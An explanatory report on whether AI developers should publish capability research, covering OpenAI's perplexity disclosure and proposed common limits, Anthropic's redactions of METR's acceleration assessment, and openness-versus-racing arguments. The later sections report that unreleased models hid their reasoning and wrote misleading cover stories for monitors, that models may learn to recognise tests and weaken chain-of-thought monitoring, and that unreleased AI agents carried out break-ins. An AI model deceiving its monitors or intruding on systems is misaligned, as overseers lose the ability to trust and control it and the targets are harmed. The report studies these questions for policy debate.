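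All these deadlines start when the company discovers the incident or decides how serious it is. A developer that monitors its agents badly therefore has more time to report a break-in than one that detects it immediately. If Anthropic first learned of its April breaches in late July, it could have reported them three months after they happened and still met California's 15-day deadline.

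## Should AI developers publish capability research?

Incident-reporting laws leave AI developers largely free to decide what to publish about their models' capabilities and how to improve them. A paper on a better training method could help every competitor, including careless ones. But if developers keep their measurements secret, the public may not realise how quickly AI is improving. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published some closely guarded measurements without explaining how it had achieved the results. Earlier that month outside researchers had published a report based on similarly sensitive evidence from Anthropic, which had let them examine the evidence but removed much of it from the public version.

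### Who gains from each kind of research

Capability research can produce measurements of what models can do, forecasts of what they will be able to do next, methods for training them, code, and trained weights.

| | Attackers | Defenders | Rival developers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Little | Warning of what to prepare for | Knowledge of where they stand | Evidence for deciding when to act |
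| Forecasts | Little | Time to prepare | A reason to hurry | Time to write rules |
| Training methods | Little, unless they can train a large model | Little directly | The most | Some idea of what drives progress |
| Code and weights | The most | A model to study and build on | A shortcut, mainly for weaker rivals | A model they can test themselves |

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why code and weights help different people than a scientific paper does. Weights matter most to people who can't afford to train a model, and code to people who couldn't write it from the paper. The paper's insight matters most to highly capable groups that had almost reached it themselves. A fraudster can't do much with a more efficient training method until some company uses it to train a model and releases the weights.

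Some knowledge is far more useful for attack than for defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a uranium centrifuge's design, which doesn't help people build better nuclear bunkers. Training methods are less one-sided, because defenders can also use a better model, for instance to look for flaws in software. But defenders can usually buy access to the model without learning how its developer trained it.

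Measurements are the safest kind of capability research to publish, with some exceptions. For example, a detailed set of hacking tasks can be used to test one model and then to train the next. Forecasts carry a different risk because news of an approaching breakthrough may prompt competitors and their investors to try to get there first, though it may also help governments prepare.

### What OpenAI disclosed

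Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it skills such as following instructions and reasoning through problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's measure of how well pretraining had worked for its models since GPT-3.5.

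The measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token, the loss on that token is −ln p. Log-perplexity is the average loss over the whole text, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty is equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

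OpenAI measured this on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. It didn't state which logarithm it used, so the following values are based on natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
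| An unnamed recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Unknown |

For a typical token, the change from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the model's probability for the right answer rose from about 37% to 47%. This advantage multiplies with every token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the newer model would give the actual text a probability about ten billion times higher. Pachocki also points out that no model can reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, and that progress on the measure will look slower as models approach the unknown minimum.

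The post did not include the models' size, the data OpenAI used or the methods that produced the improvement, but Hindustan Times reported that developers typically treat figures like those it did include as trade secrets. Pachocki conceded that publishing them gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

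Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, noticed that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the scores then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Attackers gained practically nothing from this, but competitors that had concluded that pretraining was nearly exhausted now have a reason to reconsider, which may be more useful to them than knowing OpenAI's position. In Bostrom's terms this is an idea hazard, though probably a small one, because the leading developers were already investing heavily in pretraining.

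### A proposal for common limits

Pachocki published the figures partly to support an agreement between developers. He expects more "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests. Developers now rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He thinks methods like these will become less reliable, so he wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they have better methods, such as a successor to those monitors.

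Pachocki thinks this is urgent because AI might start discovering better pretraining methods itself. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 suddenly began solving important ones. He thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and that safety research probably won't keep up.

Pachocki's proposal is unfinished. The business news site PYMNTS noted that he set no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also didn't specify the safety milestone or say who would verify that a developer had met it.

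Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same code equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one divides the code into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other divides it into 130, its log-perplexity is 0.62, although it is no better at prediction. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A limit on the unadjusted score would therefore stop Anthropic's models first. OpenAI employees quickly replied that nobody had proposed using the unadjusted score and that it would be easy to correct. Davidmanheim answered that people who want a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

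The correction seems easy. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing the loss by the number of bytes in the text, which would give both models in the example the same score. Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with permission, and got 0.819. Because the model uses OpenAI's system of tokens, the two companies' scores are directly comparable.

Agreeing on the test text is harder. If developers train on the text, their models' scores no longer mean much, so somebody has to keep it secret while letting every company test their models on it. A private collection of OpenAI's code also favours models that are good at that type of code. OpenAI acknowledged that code would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

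The objection about post-training is more serious. A model can become far more capable by learning to reason step by step without predicting text any better, as Pachocki acknowledged. Mowshowitz concludes from the near-identical perplexity scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 that almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

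Zach Stein-Perlman commented on Davidmanheim's post that a developer could probably make its model's perplexity worse on purpose with little loss of useful ability. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining scores are harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy. This matters little while companies publish the figures voluntarily, because they want to look good, but a binding limit would give a company near the threshold a reason to look worse. Stein-Perlman prefers limits on computing power. He also warns that researchers would go on discovering better methods during a pause in training, so models could improve very quickly once it ended.

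Pachocki's link between perplexity and particular abilities is also uncertain. Mowshowitz accepts that mathematical ability improved along with the scores, but many other things were improving at the same time. Pachocki agrees that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes OpenAI's admission that it had little held-out data. He also raises the concern that the scores may not account for a change in OpenAI's tokenizer after GPT-4.

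These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone to limit AI development, but much weaker reasons to keep the scores secret. If a company reports the same measurement for each new model, readers can see whether its pretraining is speeding up, even if they can't compare its scores with other companies'. Mowshowitz and Ajeya Cotra of METR called on other developers to publish their scores.

### Anthropic's reasons for withholding

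Anthropic has long been reluctant to publish capability research. In 2023 it wrote that it rarely did so because it wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress, according to Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. That stated purpose differs from the purpose of a commercial embargo like the one Google DeepMind reportedly introduced. But keeping training methods secret also protects Anthropic's business, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the stated purpose matters.

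The policy had a public test in November 2026. Anthropic gave METR access to its researchers, internal estimates of progress and test scores for unreleased models so that METR could assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

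Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the types of evidence it couldn't discuss.

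Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called the decision a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

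Anthropic allowed METR to publish how fast its models were improving but not why, which is easier to defend than complete secrecy. But the rate of improvement and the reasons for it are hard to separate. Mowshowitz (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) regrets that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, or what might slow further progress. A competitor could use that analysis to decide where to invest, but a government would need it to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue, which is the main question the assessment was meant to help answer.

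Secrecy also made an earlier public statement harder to judge. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement matched the central estimate but omitted that uncertainty. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had less reason to suspect that the models had crossed it.

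OpenAI's disclosure increased the pressure on Anthropic. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspected, without inside information, that METR's unredacted report contained Anthropic's own perplexity scores. He argued that the figures couldn't be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish its own. That doesn't quite follow, since OpenAI said publication had a downside, and a company with different strengths might lose more by publishing. Anthropic may also have faced a legal obstacle, according to thezvi. It had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. During that period, a new performance figure might invite lawsuits over why investors hadn't seen it earlier. Microsoft is also publicly traded and published its score, but it had not just gone public.

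### Openness, racing and concentrated power

Anthropic's wish not to speed others up is related to an older argument about AI races. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that openness about science, source code and possibly capabilities could leave developers more closely matched when advanced AI arrives. A developer with a comfortable lead can spend several months on a safety measure, but one whose competitors are a few weeks behind may lose its lead by doing so. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was more clearly beneficial, and he expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good.

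Wasil and colleagues imagine a race between 20 large developers, all within three months of the leader. Each would feel pressure to cut back on safety, and each cutback would increase the pressure on the others. Even if 90% of developers were very careful, the careless 10% might be the first to build and deploy a dangerous system. They also think past publications increased the number of competitors. For example, DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which showed how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data, may have enabled more groups to build powerful language models. A developer can't take back a method after publishing it, so withholding the method at first leaves more time to decide.

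This argument depends on the leaders being more careful than the groups trying to catch up. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that if they aren't, concentrating power in a few firms could be undesirable. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents give some reason to doubt that they are, since the companies responsible included several that had said the most about safety. The argument also depends on a leader using its extra time for safety. A leader could instead extend its lead, and METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing faster than before.

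Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that openness protects less in AI than in software, which also favours some secrecy. They expect publication to do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI research. But their conclusion concerns only misuse, and it applies differently to the four kinds of research. For example, releasing the weights of a model that can imitate a person's voice could help thousands of fraudsters, while reporting how convincing the imitation is would give them little help and could warn banks to stop relying on voices to identify customers. Their conclusion is therefore not an argument for keeping all capability research secret.

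People who favour open research also argue that outsiders need to see what is happening inside AI companies. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves note that openness makes a laboratory's projects more visible, which is necessary for holding it accountable. Wasil and colleagues accept that secrecy can keep material from researchers who would have found flaws or dangerous behaviour. For example, a university group that studies how models deceive people can't learn much about the most advanced models from test scores. It needs to experiment on them, and perhaps to know how the developers trained them.

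Managed access can meet part of this need. METR saw far more at Anthropic than the company would have published. Wasil and colleagues propose that developers store findings in private, time-stamped collections and give access to people with a good reason. They also propose that a review board of the company's safety and security staff assess the risk of catastrophe before publication. But the company would still choose the board, and probably the people who get access. Criticism from rival developers would be useful because the company doesn't choose them, but they are the people it is least likely to admit.

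### How much time secrecy buys

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. (The British government's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber ability at 4 to 7 months.) Secret training methods probably explain only part of the gap, because open-weight developers also tend to have less computing power. Secrecy about methods therefore probably keeps open-weight models from matching a released model for less than four months.

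We can also estimate the value of a single secret by how long competitors would need to match it with other improvements. Suppose a developer discovers a way to train an equally good model with a third less computing, a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, and doesn't publish it. If competitors' efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, they will need 12 × ln 1.5 / ln g months to make up the difference.

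- If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the secret is worth about 4.4 months.
- If it improves 6-fold a year, the secret is worth about 2.7 months.

Keeping a method secret therefore delays others for less time as research speeds up. If AI speeds up capability research but speeds up safety research only slightly, withholding a method will help safety researchers less and less. The estimate also assumes that nobody else discovers the same method and that no employee takes it to a competitor, so the real delay could be shorter.

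A developer that never publishes accumulates secrets, and ten separate 1.5-fold gains would multiply to a 58-fold advantage. Competitors improving 3-fold a year would need more than three and a half years to match it. Open-weight developers are much closer behind than that, so they must be getting most of what they need by discovering it themselves, copying it or hiring people who know it. Still, the calculation suggests that withholding all research can matter much more than withholding any one paper, and Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging decisions as if the whole field would adopt them.

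When a software flaw is found, delaying publication by a few months gives the vendor time to write a patch. A general training method has no specific flaw to fix, so the benefit of a delay depends on what safety researchers and governments do in the meantime. It seems reasonable to withhold a method that would mainly make training cheaper for everyone. An embargo of about six months would probably achieve most of the benefit of withholding it, since on these estimates competitors would have caught up by then anyway. The estimates give no similar reason to delay publishing a test score or a loss figure, because competitors can't use either to train a model.

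### Results from unreleased models

Some of the most striking results of 2026 came from AI models that only their developers could use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes both as public evidence of how powerful the companies' internal models had become.

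A mathematical proof is a good result to publish from a secret model, because mathematicians can check every step without using the model. It is less useful for judging the model itself, because readers would also need to know how many problems the model failed to solve, how much computing it used and how much help it got from people. Publishing the proof may also encourage competitors as much as a test score would, because it shows that AI can do such work.

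Mills also spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In tests, some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

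OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Neither company disputed the employees' description of the models in its reply. The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, but they were anonymous, and without the test results outsiders can't tell how often the models behaved this way or how serious the behavior was. Jensen Huang called such fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers depend on, so he has an obvious interest in continued development, but the published evidence doesn't refute him either. Congressman Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

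One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. That would keep the weights from attackers and might delay imitators, who can learn from a model once it is on sale. It wouldn't protect anyone from a model that misbehaves during training or testing. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The companies could also use these models to build stronger ones, while universities and smaller firms worked with weaker versions.

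Public knowledge of AI would then fall further behind, because developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. This had already started to happen by November 2026. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and these accounted for much of the acceleration that METR measured. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace of progress had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. The internal models made that argument untenable. If developers stop releasing their strongest models, they will have to publish measurements during development for outsiders to know how capable those models are.
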